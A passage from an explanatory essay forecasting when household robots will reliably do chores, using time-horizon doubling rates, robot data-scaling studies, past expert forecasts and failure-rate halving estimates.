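| Doubling time | Completes the day half the time | Completes the day 99 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, roughly the recent pace for software | End of 2028 | Mid-2031 |
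| 7 months, the pace for software from 2019 to 2025 | Mid-2030 | Early 2035 |
| 20 months, the pace for Tesla's driving software | 2037 | 2050 |

The starting point is generous, because Figure's robot had practised its three chores elsewhere, but the dates depend more on the doubling time. If the robot's horizon for new chores is ten seconds, it needs about five more doublings. That moves the last date in the table from 2050 to about 2059, and the first by less than two years.

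A more serious doubt is that a chore's length may not be what makes it hard for a robot. DYNA's robot can fold napkins all day with few failures, but robots fail about half the time at inserting a key, which takes a person seconds. Difficulty seems to depend more on contact, precision and unfamiliar objects than on duration. METR found a similar problem with video, where the length of a clip is a poor guide to how hard the questions are, and it advises against using horizons in such cases. A horizon for housework might be equally meaningless.

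### What does more data do for robots?

The case for robots catching up depends heavily on training data. More data improved language models fairly predictably, and recent experiments suggest that it helps robots too.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) compares how robot models trained on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data handle skills and situations they had not practised. More data raised one robot's score by 17.7 points, although that robot had supplied less than 2% of the training data. The model must have learned mostly from data collected on other bodies, which is encouraging because nobody can collect 30,000 hours on every new robot. The researchers did not keep the amount of computing equal, so more data may not explain the whole gain. Another robot dropped cups more often because its gripper couldn't hold large containers securely, a physical limit that more data would not remove.

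If the 17.7 points cover the full range from 300 to 30,000 hours, each doubling of the data added about 2.7 points. At that rate, a robot that succeeds 60% of the time would need almost 15 more doublings to reach 99%, or roughly 85,000 years of recordings. This crude extrapolation is close to Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap. Adding hours probably won't be enough unless each hour also becomes more useful.

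Human video is the most promising way to get more hours of training data. *EgoScale* (2026) reports models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. After further training for the robot, average task completion improved consistently with more video. This is evidence against Brooks's view that such video can't teach dexterity, but it doesn't refute him, because the robot still needed its own training.

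*EgoScale* also found that how well a model predicted human hand movements was a good guide to how well the robot later performed. Developers could therefore compare datasets on a computer and save slow robot trials for the best ones.

In both papers, researchers tested their own models, so neither is an independent check. The first GE-Act model came from AgiBot, a Chinese company that sells humanoids, so there is probably a commercial interest behind the new version too. Figure also has a commercial interest, and it published its results from unfamiliar homes without peer review. A stronger test would have an outside laboratory choose the homes and chores, run the robot and publish every attempt.

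Other research is less encouraging. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) finds that varied scenes in the training data help more than varied skills, which complicates earlier work suggesting that variety was almost all that mattered. It also notes that current robot models struggle to adapt to new tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats breadth and precision as largely separate. A robot might learn to recognise and grasp almost anything in a kitchen and still be unable to thread a needle, because precise work needs its own data.

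Repeating the same data helps only up to a point. *Mind to Hand* (2025) tests a formula from language research in which each repetition of the data is worth less than the one before by a fraction 1 − e^(−1/R). If R is 15, that fraction is about 6%, and even endless repetition is worth at most about 16 times the original data. The formula closely predicted the robot model's errors on data held back from training, though those errors aren't the same as failed chores. Extra computing power can therefore make up for some missing data, but not when thousands of times more data is needed.

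There is less evidence about how size affects robot models, because researchers often take the size from the vision-language model they start with. Even in text, Mertens and colleagues found that larger models did better mainly on short tasks, while newer models did better on both short and long ones.

### Who expects capable robots, and by when?

Company heads have a direct interest in predicting early dates, which helps them attract investors, staff and customers. In July 2024 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have useful humanoids working in its own factories in 2025 and hoped to make large numbers for other companies in 2026. In January 2026 he conceded that the robots were still not doing a material amount of work in those factories. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that many humanoids would use, said in March 2025 that humanoids were less than five years away from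 wide use in manufacturing.

Researchers have interests too. Moravec co-founded Seegrid, which sells self-driving vehicles for warehouses, and Brooks sells warehouse robots as well.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any human work by 1980 | Missed |
| Moravec, 2000 and 2008 | Robots able to do almost any simple chore by about 2010 | Missed |
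| Musk, 2024 | Useful humanoids in Tesla's factories in 2025 | Missed, by his own account |
| Huang, 2025 | Humanoids in wide use in manufacturing by early 2030 | Open |
| Brooks, 2025 | Robot hands that customers can deploy still far worse than human hands after 2036 | Open |
| Moravec, 1995 | No job that people do better than robots by 2040 | Open |

Every forecast that has come due was too early. That is a good reason to distrust a company that promises a household robot in two years, but a much weaker reason to expect to wait a century. The robot that Moravec forecast for 2010 is 16 years late. If his forecast for 2040 is equally late, it will come true in 2056.

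Even well-known sceptics often think in terms of decades. *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Brooks called his predictions "a little too optimistic" overall in his January 2026 scorecard. The same newspaper, which is unenthusiastic about humanoids, has described working versions as decades away.

### Rare failures

Unreliability may delay useful robots more than anything else. Moravec drew this lesson from small companies whose factory robots worked technically but failed commercially. Customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, rolled over someone's foot or fell down the stairs, but accepted those that went six months between such failures.

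A household robot that does ten chores a day would do about 1,800 in six months, so one failure in that time means a success rate of about 99.95%. Figure's robot fails 44% of the time, so its failure rate would have to halve almost ten times to reach that level.

| How fast the failure rate halves | Based on | One failure in six months by |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1.7 years | The first 50 BEHAVIOR tasks, where failures fell from 88% to 59% in about a year | About 2043 |
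| Every 2.2 to 2.8 years | The text tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied | 2047 to 2053 |

These dates are mostly later than the ones based on METR's time horizons, a measure on which AI progress in text looks very fast. Mertens and colleagues' results show how both can be true. In their data, the length of task that a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, while the failure rate takes more than two years to halve. Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models, so a small gain in reliability let them take on much longer tasks. The failure rate matters more for a household robot, which can break things when it makes a mistake.

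The halving might not stay steady, either. Moravec describes engineers fixing the most frequent failures first, then finding rarer ones. Each round takes longer because engineers have to observe thousands of chores to study an accident that happens once in a thousand.

A robot may not need to be this reliable if it can stop and ask for help. Ambi's parcel robots already earn money while needing a person a few times an hour. Allowing home robots to ask for help could make them useful years earlier. But a robot that regularly needs help has not matched a person, and asking for help is too late if the robot has already fallen on someone.

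### Slow trials, chips and power

Physical trials are slow, but companies can run many at once. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once every six months, a company needs about 18 months of operation without a failure, which 18 robots could complete in one month. However, a major software update could introduce new failures, so the company would have to repeat much of the test. Simulation helps least here, because the most important failures may be ones nobody thought to simulate.

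Limits on chips and electricity could slow the trend in AI itself. Mertens and colleagues say a slowdown might begin in computing power, hardware progress or algorithm improvements. If a household robot's horizon doubled every four months until the end of 2028, and only once a year after that, the date for a reliable eight-hour day would move from mid-2031 to mid-2036. That is still well within the case for decades.

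A robot's own power supply is a smaller problem. The graphics card that roughly matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power uses about 450 watts, while a brain uses about 20, so a robot carrying one would drain its battery quickly. But the robot could send the slower planning to a computer elsewhere in the house or in a data centre, and handle only balance and reflexes on board.

From the same starting point, a reliable eight-hour day would be a century away if the horizon doubled once every seven years, about a quarter of the pace of Tesla's driving software. The trend could also stop altogether, for example if robots ran out of useful data or if no one could build a durable hand. The case for decades depends on the trend continuing, and we can't be sure from the progress of language models that it will.
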